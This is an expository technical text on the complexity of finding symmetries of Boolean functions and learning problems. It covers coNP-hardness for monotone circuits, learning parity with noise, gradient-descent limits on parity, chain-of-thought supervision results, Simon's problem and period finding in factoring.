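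If v is a flip symmetry of a monotone function f, then f ignores every position in v. To see why, take any input x. Let a be x with every position in v set to 0, and let b be x with those positions set to 1. Adding v to a gives b, so f(a) = f(b). Because f is monotone, f(x) lies between f(a) and f(b), so it equals both. This holds for every x, so f ignores all the positions in v. The function "x₁ or x₂" is monotone and ignores neither bit, so it has only the trivial symmetry.

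For monotone circuits, the existence question comes down to whether the function ignores any of its bits. This puts the question in coNP, because a "no" answer can be proved by giving, for each bit, one input where flipping that bit changes the output.

The problem is also coNP-hard, but the proof has to handle any NOTs in φ. Xu gives each variable xⱼ a partner yⱼ that stands for NOT xⱼ and replaces every negated variable in φ with its partner. The new circuit outputs 1 whenever some variable and its partner are both 1. Otherwise it outputs 1 only if b is 1, every pair has at least one 1, and the rewritten φ is true.

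The output of this circuit depends on every variable and every partner. When yⱼ = 1 and all other inputs are 0, changing xⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, and the same holds with xⱼ and yⱼ swapped. The output depends on the bit b only if some input makes the rewritten φ true with exactly one 1 in each pair, and such an input is a satisfying assignment of the original φ. So the circuit has a nontrivial flip symmetry exactly when φ has no solution. Deciding whether a monotone circuit has such a symmetry is therefore coNP-complete under an ordinary deterministic reduction.

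### The gap between coNP and Sigma-2

For general circuits, the form of the existence question places it in Sigma-2. Xu's main complexity theorem is that the question is not among the hardest problems in Sigma-2 unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of classes that begins with P, NP and coNP. Sigma-2 is on the next level, and each further level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". The collapse in the theorem would mean that alternations beyond the third level add no power. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely.

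The theorem adapts an older result about reorderings. The Boolean isomorphism problem asks whether renaming the variables of one formula can make it equivalent to another. *The Boolean Isomorphism Problem* (Agrawal and Thierauf, 1996) proved that this problem is not complete for Sigma-2 unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. That settled a question that *On the Computational Complexity of some Classical Equivalence Relations on Boolean Functions* (Borchert, Ranjan and Stephan, 1995) had left open.

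The proof shows how a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a verifier with limited power, who doesn't trust him, that no renaming of variables turns one formula into the other. She secretly picks one of the two formulas, renames its variables at random, and asks him which formula she started from. If no renaming turns one into the other, he can always work out the answer. If one does, the renamed versions of the two formulas are indistinguishable as functions, so he can only guess.

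The scrambled formula's length, or some other feature of how it is written, might still reveal its origin, so the verifier first rewrites it with a randomized method whose output depends only on the function and the method's random choices. Agrawal and Thierauf took this method from Bshouty and colleagues' work on learning formulas. It requires an oracle that answers NP questions. With that oracle, non-isomorphism has a one-round interactive proof, and earlier theorems imply that the hierarchy would collapse if the complement of a Sigma-2-complete problem had such a proof.

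For flip symmetries of a single function, Xu replaces the guessing game with an estimate of the index. Flips can turn f into 2ⁿ distinct functions if its only symmetry is trivial, and at most half as many if it has another. The verifier chooses a random filter that lets each rewritten circuit through with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and the prover tries to find a flipped version of f that gets through. The prover can succeed with probability at most 1/4 if f has a nontrivial symmetry, and at least 3/8 if it has none, apart from a tiny chance in the latter case that the rewriting fails. Repeating the test distinguishes the two cases.

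The argument relies on the symmetries forming a group. Flip symmetries always include the trivial one, and their number is a power of two, so the index drops by at least half as soon as a second symmetry exists. In a general Sigma-2 problem, the choices that work can form any set, of any size. Xu found that, because of the group structure, the most direct way of encoding a general Sigma-2 problem as a symmetry problem also fails.

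The exact complexity of the existence problem for general circuits is still open. The problem may be coNP-complete, as it is for monotone circuits, or somewhat harder. The exact complexity of Boolean isomorphism has also been open since the 1990s, and *The Complexity of Boolean Constraint Isomorphism* describes it as unknown. Xu's collapse theorem calls for more caution than the coNP results because it depends on fine details of how the rewriting method behaves, and the preprint's computer checks do not replace independent review of that step.

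### When the solutions are listed

All these results assume that a circuit describes the function compactly. If the searcher has a list of the solutions instead, finding flip symmetries is easy. A flip symmetry must send the first solution to some solution on the list, so with m solutions there are at most m candidates, and the searcher can check each one against the list.

Reorderings don't become easy when the solutions are listed. Cristiano's 2026 report, *The Complexity Landscape of Boolean Formula Isomorphism*, separates two sources of difficulty in Boolean isomorphism: finding the renaming and testing whether the renamed formulas are equivalent. Listing the solutions makes the equivalence test easy, but the remaining problem of finding the renaming is exactly as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether relabelling the vertices of one graph can turn it into another.

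For unlabelled data, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves all the probabilities of the data distribution unchanged. For example, mirror images of faces are about as common as the originals. *Learning Linear Symmetries in Data Using Moment Matching* (Hagemeyer, 2022) shows that deciding whether a distribution has a nontrivial linear symmetry is at least as hard as the graph automorphism problem. That problem asks whether some nontrivial relabelling of a graph's vertices leaves its edges unchanged.

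The reduction turns a graph with n vertices into a distribution in n dimensions. Each vertex becomes a point of weight 1, one unit along its own axis. Each edge becomes a point of weight 2, the sum of the points for its two ends. Dividing by the total weight turns these weights into probabilities.

Take three vertices in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. The distribution has five points:

| Part of the graph | Point | Probability |
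|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1/7 |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1/7 |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/7 |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2/7 |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1) | 2/7 |

A linear symmetry must send each point to a point with the same probability. It therefore permutes the three vertex points, so it only reorders the coordinates. It must also send edge points to edge points. Swapping coordinates 1 and 3 exchanges (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so it is a symmetry, which corresponds to reversing the row. Swapping coordinates 1 and 2 sends (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1), which has probability zero, so it isn't a symmetry. The only other reordering that works is the trivial one.

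Other graphs give distributions with no nontrivial linear symmetry. One example is a triangle with a single extra vertex attached to one corner and a chain of two vertices attached to another. It has six vertices and six edges, so its distribution has twelve points. Any symmetry must map the short tail to itself and the long tail to itself, and therefore fix every vertex.

### How hard graph automorphism is

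Hagemeyer concludes from this reduction that finding symmetries is "very hard in general", even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. The reduction supports a much weaker claim than the NP-hardness results for circuits do, because nobody has shown that graph automorphism is NP-hard, and there are good reasons to think it isn't.

Graph automorphism is no harder than graph isomorphism. To test whether some automorphism takes vertex u to vertex v, one can mark u in one copy of the graph and v in another, and ask whether the marked copies are isomorphic. Trying every pair of vertices shows whether any nontrivial automorphism exists. As Cristiano recalls, graph isomorphism cannot be NP-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, so the same holds for graph automorphism.

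László Babai has also found an algorithm for graph isomorphism that runs in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent of n grows only like a power of log n. When n is 1,000, for example, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Both are too many steps to run, but practical programs rarely take anywhere near as many as Babai's worst-case bound. The best-known program, nauty, routinely handles graphs with thousands of vertices, and similar programs handle many sparse graphs with millions, although specially constructed graphs can still slow them down. Xu used nauty to compute the symmetries of arithmetic rules.

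For a distribution given as a finite list of weighted points, finding a linear symmetry is also no harder than graph isomorphism. If the points span the space, we can stretch the space so that the weighted points have the same average squared size in every direction. Every linear symmetry then preserves the dot product between any two points. Conversely, any relabelling of the points that preserves their weights and dot products comes from a linear symmetry. So we can draw a graph with one vertex per point, colour the vertices by weight and the edges by dot product, and look for its automorphisms.

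The difficulty changes if a circuit specifies the distribution. Suppose the relative probability of each bit string x is 1 + f(x), where a circuit computes f. The distribution then has exactly the same flip symmetries as f, so deciding whether a nontrivial one exists is as hard as it was for circuits. The problem is far easier in Hagemeyer's example, and even for a list of points, the worst case depends on special structure. When the data vary by a different amount along each principal direction, the covariance matrix narrows the search to choosing which of those directions to reverse.

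## Parity, where the symmetries and the answer are the same secret

A searcher with only random examples can fail on functions that would be trivial for someone with the circuit. The standard example is parity over a secret set of positions, written as an n-bit string s with a 1 at each position in the set. The output f(x) is 1 if x has an odd number of ones at those positions and 0 otherwise, so f(x) = s·x, the sum of the products sᵢxᵢ modulo 2. The searcher knows that the function is a parity but doesn't know s. The reference group is again the flip patterns.

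### Eight symmetries and one secret

As in the Fourier expansion, a pattern v is a symmetry if it flips an even number of the secret positions, and otherwise it changes the output on every input. Unlike in the AND construction, every approximate symmetry is therefore exact, so accepting approximate symmetries doesn't make the search easier.

For s = 1011, positions 1, 3 and 4 count. Eight of the sixteen patterns overlap them in an even number of places:

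0000, 0011, 0100, 0111, 1001, 1010, 1101, 1110.

Three of these generate the rest: 0100 flips position 2, which doesn't affect the parity, 1010 flips positions 1 and 3, and 1001 flips positions 1 and 4. For example, 1010 ⊕ 1001 = 0011.

Someone who has these three patterns can work out s, since each of them must overlap s in an even number of places:

- 0100 gives s₂ = 0
- 1010 gives s₁ + s₃ = 0
- 1001 gives s₁ + s₄ = 0

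Because 1 + 1 = 0, the last two equations mean that s₁, s₃ and s₄ are equal, so s is either 1011 or 0000. If s were 0000, f would be constant and all sixteen patterns would be symmetries, so s must be 1011.

Finding the symmetries from s is just as easy. We pick one position that counts. For every other position, we flip it alone if it doesn't count, and together with the chosen position if it does. These n − 1 patterns generate the whole invariance group. For s = 1011 with position 1 chosen, they are the three patterns above.

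Both translations take at most about n³ steps. An efficient method for finding the invariance group would therefore give an efficient method for learning the function, and the reverse is also true. For parity these are the same problem, whatever access the searcher has. (A parity and its negation have the same symmetries, but if the task might be a negated parity, one clean labelled example settles which it is.)

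### Learning from clean examples

Each labelled example is a linear equation in the bits of s. Suppose the searcher sees 1100 with label 1, 0110 with label 1, 0011 with label 0 and 0111 with label 0. The last two equations are s₃ + s₄ = 0 and s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0, so s₂ = 0. The first two then give s₁ = 1 and s₃ = 1, and s₃ + s₄ = 0 gives s₄ = 1.

Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, finds s in about n³ steps. It needs n independent equations, and n + 10 random examples contain them with probability above 99.9%. For n = 100, about 110 examples and a million steps are enough to pick s out of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

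Half of all flip patterns are symmetries of a parity, but checking a particular one by direct comparison takes roughly 10¹⁵ random examples for 100-bit inputs. Among m examples there are about m²/2 pairs, and the two n-bit inputs in a pair differ by exactly that pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it takes about 2^(n/2) examples to expect one such pair. Gaussian elimination finds all the symmetries from 110 examples.

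The difference comes from knowing that f is a parity. For any two examples x and x′ with the same label, x ⊕ x′ is then a symmetry, because s·(x ⊕ x′) = s·x ⊕ s·x′ = 0. The searcher can't choose which symmetry she gets, but she doesn't need to. Even a single example with label 0 is a symmetry. The eight symmetries of the parity with s = 1011 are the eight inputs on which it outputs 0. For an arbitrary function, two equal labels don't establish a symmetry, so she again has to wait for pairs.

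### Adding noise

Now suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. This is called learning parity with noise, or LPN. The examples still contain enough information to identify s. If 10% of labels are wrong, the true s agrees with about 90% of them, and every other string agrees with about half. For n = 100, a few hundred examples are enough to distinguish s from the other strings, but the obvious method tries all 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

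Gaussian elimination fails because it adds many equations together, and their errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that the sum of t noisy labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ. With 10% noise, one label is right 90% of the time, a sum of two is right 82% of the time, a sum of ten is right 55.4% of the time, and a sum of fifty is right 50.0007% of the time. On 100 bits, Gaussian elimination typically adds about fifty examples for each bit of s.

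A crude remedy is to pick 100 examples, hope that all their labels are correct, solve for s, and test the result on other examples. All 100 labels are correct about once in 38,000 attempts, and a laptop can make that many. For n = 1,000, it would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the best methods of this general kind as 2 to a power proportional to ηn.

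Blum and colleagues' own algorithm adds together far fewer examples than Gaussian elimination, at the price of collecting many more. For n = 100, one version goes as follows:

1. Draw about 134 million examples and divide the 100 positions into four blocks of 25.
2. Group the examples by their last block. In each group, pick one example and add it to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros. Discard the one picked.
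3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. The remaining strings are zero outside the first block, and each is the sum of eight original examples.
4. Look for the string 1000…0 among them. It turns up about 63% of the time, and the sum of its eight labels is then a noisy reading of s₁.

With 10% noise, this reading is right 58% of the time. A majority vote over 1,000 readings from fresh examples gets s₁ wrong less than once in a million. The same method recovers the other bits. With the best choice of block size, the time and the number of examples both grow as 2^O(n/log n), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. This is only slightly better than 2ⁿ.

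In 2005 Vadim Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples needed to a little more than n by summing real examples to generate artificial ones, but his algorithm takes 2^O(n/log log n) time. Kothari, Lin and Manohar report in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) that his algorithm and the earlier one are still the best known after more than 20 years.

Cryptographers rely on this lack of progress when they use LPN for secret-key encryption and message authentication. LPN is also one of the few known foundations for public-key encryption. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that it has weaker theoretical support than Learning With Errors, a similar problem over larger numbers. An efficient method for typical instances of Learning With Errors would also solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems, while the corresponding results for LPN are much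 more limited. Their paper extends these results to noise levels low enough for public-key encryption, but only by assuming that two decoding problems are hard simultaneously, which they call a non-standard assumption. The main evidence that LPN is hard is therefore decades of failed attempts to solve it efficiently.

An efficient algorithm for finding the flip symmetries of a parity from noisy random examples would break cryptographic schemes based on learning parity with noise (LPN). The hardness of LPN is average-case, unlike the worst-case NP-hardness results for circuits, but nobody has proved it.

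### Why averages reveal almost nothing

One barrier for parity has been proved, even without noise, for learners that use the data only through averages. In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, the learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over all the data, to within some tolerance τ. For example, the learner can request the share of inputs whose first two bits are equal and whose label is 1. A tolerance of 0.001 corresponds roughly to averaging over a million examples.

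Such answers give so little information about s because the 2ⁿ parity functions are orthogonal. If we write the labels as +1 and −1, the label of x is the parity function χ_s(x) from the Fourier expansion. For two different secrets s and t, the product χ_s(x)·χ_t(x) is the parity over the positions where s and t differ. Flipping one of those positions in x reverses the product's sign, so the product is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and its average is zero. A guess that is wrong in even one bit of s therefore predicts the labels no better than a coin toss.

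Since y is either +1 or −1, we can write any query as q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), where b also lies between −1 and 1. The average of a(x) is the same for every secret s. Only the average of b(x)·χ_s(x), the correlation between b and the true parity, depends on s. Because the parities are orthogonal, a version of Pythagoras's theorem shows that the squares of b's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of b², which is at most 1. So b can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² parities.

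For every other secret, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer to the query, and it contains no information about s. A query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² secrets. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a billion queries rule out at most 10¹⁵ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possibilities. Accepting a rough predictor doesn't help either. A predictor that is right on more than 51% of inputs has a correlation above 0.02 with the true parity, and no predictor can have a correlation that high with more than 2,500 parities.

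The argument doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. It is consistent with the success of Gaussian elimination because that method combines individual examples rather than averaging them.

Testing a symmetry means comparing two inputs, but allowing queries about pairs of examples doesn't make parity efficiently learnable. Blum and colleagues prove that even queries about groups of up to about log n examples don't allow efficient learning of any class of functions that ordinary queries can't already learn slightly better than chance.

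### What gradient descent sees

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that most reduces the error. The gradient, which gives this direction, is an average over data. Suppose the network's output on x is p(x), and g(x) is the list of derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. For squared error, the gradient is

average of p(x)·g(x) − average of y·g(x).

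Only the second term involves the labels, and each of its entries is a correlation with the secret parity. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) uses the Pythagorean argument to show that the squared length of this term, averaged over all secrets, is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² bounds the average squared length of g(x). The part of the gradient that depends on s is therefore smaller than G by a factor of about 2^(n/2), which is about 33,000 for n = 30 and 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

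In practice, a training program estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. At n = 30, reducing that error to the size of the signal would take a batch of around a billion examples, which is about the number of possible inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10n units on random parities. The network was wide enough to represent every parity on n bits. As n increased, its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell, and at around n = 30 it did no better than chance within any reasonable training time. Since the bound holds for any g, a deeper or wider network would not help.

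But the bound doesn't quite prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, because the gradients on individual random inputs can contain enough information to reconstruct the parity (Abbe and Sandon, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, 2020). *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the outcome depends on how precise the gradients are compared with the batch size. If gradient entries between −1 and 1 are accurate to better than 1/(8b) for batches of size b, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. For batches of 100, this only requires a precision of 1/800. With much coarser gradients or much larger batches, gradient descent can do no more than statistical queries can.

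The proof constructs networks whose gradient updates carry out the steps of the algorithm they imitate. There is no reason to expect a network with ordinary random starting weights to do this. Still, the claim that no architecture can learn parity by gradient descent is false unless it includes conditions on precision and batch size.

### Choosing the inputs

Finding s is much easier for a learner who can choose the inputs. The input with a single 1 in position i gives the output sᵢ, so n queries are enough. For s = 1011, the queries 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 return 1, 0, 1 and 1.

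Noise adds little difficulty here. If each query gets a fresh error, she can repeat the query and take a majority vote. If errors persist when she repeats a query, she can instead pick a random input r and compare the answers for r and for r with position i flipped. Without noise, the two answers differ exactly when sᵢ is 1. With 10% noise, this comparison is right 82% of the time, and each new r gives an independent reading. For n = 100, using 57 choices of r takes 5,757 queries and recovers all of s with probability above 99.9%.

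Choosing the inputs helps because the searcher can then isolate one bit of s by adding two noisy labels, instead of the many she would need with random examples.

### When only a few bits matter

In a sparse parity, only a small number k of the n positions count, so there are far fewer possible secrets. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600, and a computer can try them all. The symmetries are also simpler, because flipping any one of the n − k irrelevant bits is a symmetry. Without noise, Gaussian elimination still works. With noise, researchers commonly conjecture that every method needs a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k.

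For sparse parities, the orthogonality argument uses their number, roughly nᵏ for fixed k, in place of 2ⁿ. When k is small, the argument does not rule out learning by gradient descent, and Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that gradient descent can succeed. They trained a wide range of architectures on up to 30 bits with k between 2 and 4. Each of their main configurations, at some learning rate, solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is near the limit for statistical queries.

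For most of the training, the error stayed close to 50%, and then it suddenly dropped. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant positions from the start. The network gradually amplifies this difference long before its predictions improve. If it were searching blindly until it got lucky, some of their million trials would have succeeded early, but none did.

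In a summary of later work, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least about n^(k−1) training steps. Under that conjecture, each additional secret position multiplies this minimum by n, so revealing part of the answer could save many steps. The paper uses a chain of parities in which each answer is an input to the next, so knowing an earlier answer turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one.

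### Supervising the intermediate steps

Several results from 2024 to 2026 concern training data that includes the intermediate steps as well as the final label. For s = 1011, the steps could be the running totals x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₃, and x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄. Language models can be trained to write out such steps, which researchers call a chain of thought.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn parity from data that includes the steps, with a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to n. Without the steps, and with limited memory during training, it needs a number of examples exponential in k. The trained network's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier positions to use, also reveals the secret, because at each step it falls almost entirely on the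 next secret position.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, arrange the steps of the parity computation as a tree. For example, eight secret bits form four pairs, the parities of those pairs form two new pairs, and so on up to the answer. If the training data contains the correct value at every node, a one-layer transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update. They also prove that without intermediate values, when the number of secret bits k is proportional to the input length n, no polynomial number of updates is enough for a method whose gradients carry a tiny, adversarially chosen error.

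The steps help so much because they turn the problem into a series of n-way choices, each with a clear signal. Two consecutive running totals differ by one secret bit of the input, so a searcher can compare this difference with each of the n input bits. The right bit matches on every example, while a wrong one matches only half the time. For n = 100, twenty examples single out the right bit with a probability of about 99.99%.

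The steps can also contain mistakes or be gradually removed during training. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), several sources write out the steps in different orders and make random mistakes, which carry over into later steps. The full traces still make learning tractable, while learning from the final answers alone remains as hard as LPN. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) analyses a network whose training starts with the full chain and then shortens it in phases. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the same idea for transformers and proves a lower bound for gradient methods.

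But whoever writes out the running totals must already know s, so these results show how to teach a network a secret, not how a network can discover one. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) comes closer to removing the teacher, since the network develops its own intermediate representations instead of copying written steps. However, its training labels follow a curriculum that starts with the parity of the first bits and adds one bit at a time. The theory covers only the parity of all n bits, where there is no secret set to find, and assumes that the network learns each phase perfectly. The experiments do include secret subsets.

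### What Vaintrob concludes for interpretability

In *The subset parity learning problem*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that most interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, don't know about the parity barrier and should. He compares gradient descent on parity to a treasure hunt with a box that displays "warmer" or "colder" when pressed. The reading is based on the treasure's location with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and is otherwise random. One commenter estimated that it would take about 2²⁰⁰ presses to work out which reading was correct.

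Vaintrob attributes the barrier to parity's lack of partial solutions. A network that has found all but one of the secret positions is still right only half the time, so getting that far does not reduce its error. He infers that anything a network does learn must come from simpler pieces that gradient descent can find and that each already reduce the error.

Vaintrob argues mainly against the idea that training finds the best solution, or samples from the solutions that a Bayesian statistician would consider most probable. The parity solution is short and perfectly accurate, but gradient descent still doesn't find it. If language models have to learn parity-like reasoning, he expects them to do so through intermediate tasks that make the learning easier, and to end up with methods that work but aren't the most efficient. An interpretability researcher who assumes that a network has found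 the neatest algorithm could therefore be looking for an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

Whether this matters depends on how often real tasks resemble parity. A commenter called the problem "pathological in some sense", and Vaintrob agreed that this was a crux but wasn't sure which way he leaned. He wrote that much of human thinking seems highly parallel, but that the brain may also have long sequential processes that give no partial results. He also granted that treating training as Bayesian can be reasonable for simple circuits inside a network, or for small changes around a solution the network has already found. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the gradient argument somewhat beyond parity, to families of functions whose values are only almost pairwise independent.

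Vaintrob overstates the barrier when he applies it to any architecture of polynomial size and any batch size, because Abbe and colleagues' constructions are exceptions. He calls his proof "handwavy", and his conclusion about ordinary networks doesn't depend on the stronger claim. He points out that the barrier doesn't limit what a language model can do by reasoning. A model that has read enough mathematics may recognise the problem and apply linear algebra, without learning the parity through gradient updates.

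The barrier also limits only what training can find. Anyone with a network that already computes a parity can recover s and all of the parity's flip symmetries by running the network on n chosen inputs.

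## Hidden periods, where queries or even the full code do not reveal the symmetry

Parity is easy for a searcher who can choose her inputs. For other functions, choosing inputs barely helps, and sometimes even having the complete code doesn't. The standard examples have a hidden period, a secret shift of the input that never changes the output. The searcher knows from the start that such a shift exists and can check a proposed one with one or two evaluations, but finding it is hard.

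### Simon's problem

In Simon's problem, which Daniel Simon introduced in 1994, a function f on n bits takes each of its values exactly twice, at x and at x ⊕ s, for some secret nonzero string s. The flip pattern s is therefore its only nontrivial symmetry. *Quantum computing from a mathematical perspective* (2018) works through a four-bit example in which 1010 and 1111 both give the output 6, so s must be 1010 ⊕ 1111 = 0101.

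One such match is enough to find the symmetry, but matches are rare because each input has only one partner among the other 2ⁿ − 1. With a parity, any two inputs with equal labels also give a symmetry, and such pairs are common because half of all inputs share each label.

The number of queries needed to find a match follows from the same reasoning as the birthday puzzle, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely because they form 253 pairs. Suppose s is random and the output values are random labels. Until the first match, each answer is a new label, and the searcher learns only that s is not x ⊕ x′ for any two inputs x and x′ she has queried. After q queries without a match, she has ruled out at most q(q − 1)/2 of the 2ⁿ − 1 candidates for s, however she chose the queries. The probability that she has found a match within q queries is therefore at most q(q − 1)/2 divided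 by 2ⁿ − 1, and this bound reaches one half when q is about 2^(n/2).

For n = 20, it takes at least 1,025 queries to have an even chance of finding a match. For n = 128, it takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries, or 585 years at a billion queries per second.

No classical method can do much better than this, and a simple one comes close. The searcher queries every input whose first half is all zeros and every input whose second half is all zeros. If s consists of the halves a and b, then the inputs (a, 0) and (0, b) differ by exactly s, so they give the same output. This method always succeeds and takes 2,047 queries for n = 20. Random examples also produce a match after roughly 2^(n/2) draws, so choosing the inputs saves only a constant factor.

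This bound doesn't rely on any unproven assumption, but the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) stress that it counts queries, not ordinary computing steps. Someone who has the circuit may need no queries at all. *Demonstration of Algorithmic Quantum Speedup for an Abelian Hidden Subgroup Problem* (2024) builds its test functions directly from the secret s, where a 0 means copy a bit and a 1 means apply an exclusive-or. For s = 011, such a circuit can copy the first bit and output the exclusive-or of the other two, so anyone who reads it can see that flipping the last two bits together doesn't change the output.

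Simon's problem also differs from parity in how much the symmetry reveals about the function. A parity is determined by its symmetries, but the output values in Simon's problem are arbitrary, so a learner who knows s still has to look up 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them.

### What a quantum computer does differently

Simon's quantum algorithm finds s with about n queries. Each query evaluates f on a superposition, a weighted combination of all 2ⁿ inputs. Measuring the output leaves an equal combination of the two inputs that produce it, x and x ⊕ s. Measuring the input at this point would return one of the two at random, which reveals nothing about s.

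The algorithm instead applies a Fourier transform, which gives each string y a weight proportional to

(−1)^(x·y) + (−1)^((x⊕s)·y) = (−1)^(x·y) · (1 + (−1)^(s·y)).

If y overlaps s in an odd number of places, the two terms cancel. A measurement therefore returns a random y that overlaps s in an even number of places, whatever x was. For s = 0101, three runs might return 1000, 0010 and 0101. These give the equations s₁ = 0, s₃ = 0 and s₂ + s₄ = 0 modulo 2. Since s is not zero, it must be 0101.

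The rest is Gaussian elimination, as with clean parity examples. It needs n − 1 independent equations, which take about 21 runs on average to collect for n = 20 and about 129 for n = 128. *A quantum lower bound for the query complexity of Simon's problem* proves that any quantum algorithm needs at least order n queries.

Symmetries are easier to find classically when the function has more of them. *Exact distributed quantum algorithm for generalized Simon's problem* (2023) considers functions with 2ᵏ flip symmetries whose outputs agree only on inputs that a symmetry connects. Up to constant factors, a classical algorithm needs at least the larger of k and √(2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) queries, where 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the index. Simon's problem is the case k = 1. A parity has k = n − 1 and an index of 2, so the bound falls to about n queries, which matches the query count for parity.

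### A public function with a secret period

The period of the function f(x) = aˣ mod N, the remainder when aˣ is divided by N, can be hard to find even for someone who has the code. The code is a few lines long and contains no secret. It uses repeated squaring to handle a 2,048-bit exponent in at most 4,096 multiplications.

With N = 15 and a = 7, the outputs for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on are

1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, …

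They repeat after four steps. If the reference group is the shifts by whole numbers, the symmetries are the shifts by multiples of 4.

The period also gives the factors of 15. Since 7⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 15, 7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50 is a multiple of 15. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with it. These factors are gcd(48, 15) = 3 and gcd(50, 15) = 5.

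The same steps reduce factoring to period finding for any odd N with at least two different prime factors:

1. Pick a random a below N. If a and N have a common factor, Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly and the job is done.
2. Otherwise, find the period r of aˣ mod N.
3. If r is even, let b be the remainder of a^(r/2). Then N divides b² − 1 = (b − 1)(b + 1). It doesn't divide b − 1, because r is the smallest period. If it doesn't divide b + 1 either, the greatest common divisor of b − 1 and N is a proper factor of N.
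4. If r is odd or N divides b + 1, start again with another a.

At least half of the numbers that reach step 2 work. For N = 15, only 1 and 14 fail out of the eight numbers that share no factor with 15. An efficient way to find the period would therefore break RSA encryption, which depends on factoring being hard.

Conversely, someone who knows that N is the product of two primes p and q can write down a symmetry, because (p − 1)(q − 1) is a multiple of the period. For N = 15 this gives 2 × 4 = 8, which is twice the period. Finding the exact period also requires the factors of p − 1 and q − 1, which an efficient factoring method could find too. In practice, then, knowing either the symmetry or the factors of N is enough to find the other, although computing f requires neither.

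When a and N have no common factor, aˣ mod N always has a period r. A shift by k is a symmetry exactly when aᵏ mod N is 1, so one evaluation is enough to check a given shift, whereas checking even one given flip in the AND construction was coNP-hard. Finding r is harder because it can have nearly as many digits as N. For a 2,048-bit N, trying shifts one at a time or waiting for two equal outputs would take far too long. Established classical factoring methods exploit the arithmetic of N and are much faster, but they still take more than polynomial time.

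Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers. The evidence is that decades of attempts have found no efficient method. Factoring is also unlikely to be NP-hard. In its yes-or-no form, the problem is to decide whether N has a factor below some limit. The complete list of N's prime factors is a short proof of either answer, so the problem is in both NP and coNP. If it were NP-hard, NP and coNP would be equal, which few experts expect.

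Quantum computers can factor in polynomial time with Shor's algorithm, which was inspired by Simon's and works by finding the period of f. For N = 15 and a = 7, suppose the computer evaluates f(x) = 7^x mod 15 on a superposition of the exponents 0 to 15 and measures the output 7. This leaves a superposition of the exponents 1, 5, 9 and 13. Measuring after a Fourier transform gives 0, 4, 8 or 12 with equal probability, regardless of the starting exponent. Dividing by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the denominator of 1/4 and 3/4 is the period, 4. For larger N, the period rarely divides the number of exponents exactly, so the algorithm uses more than N² exponents and finds the fraction with a small denominator closest to the measured fraction.

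### A neuron with a hidden period

Period finding can also be a learning problem. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, study a single unit that computes

f(x) = cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩).

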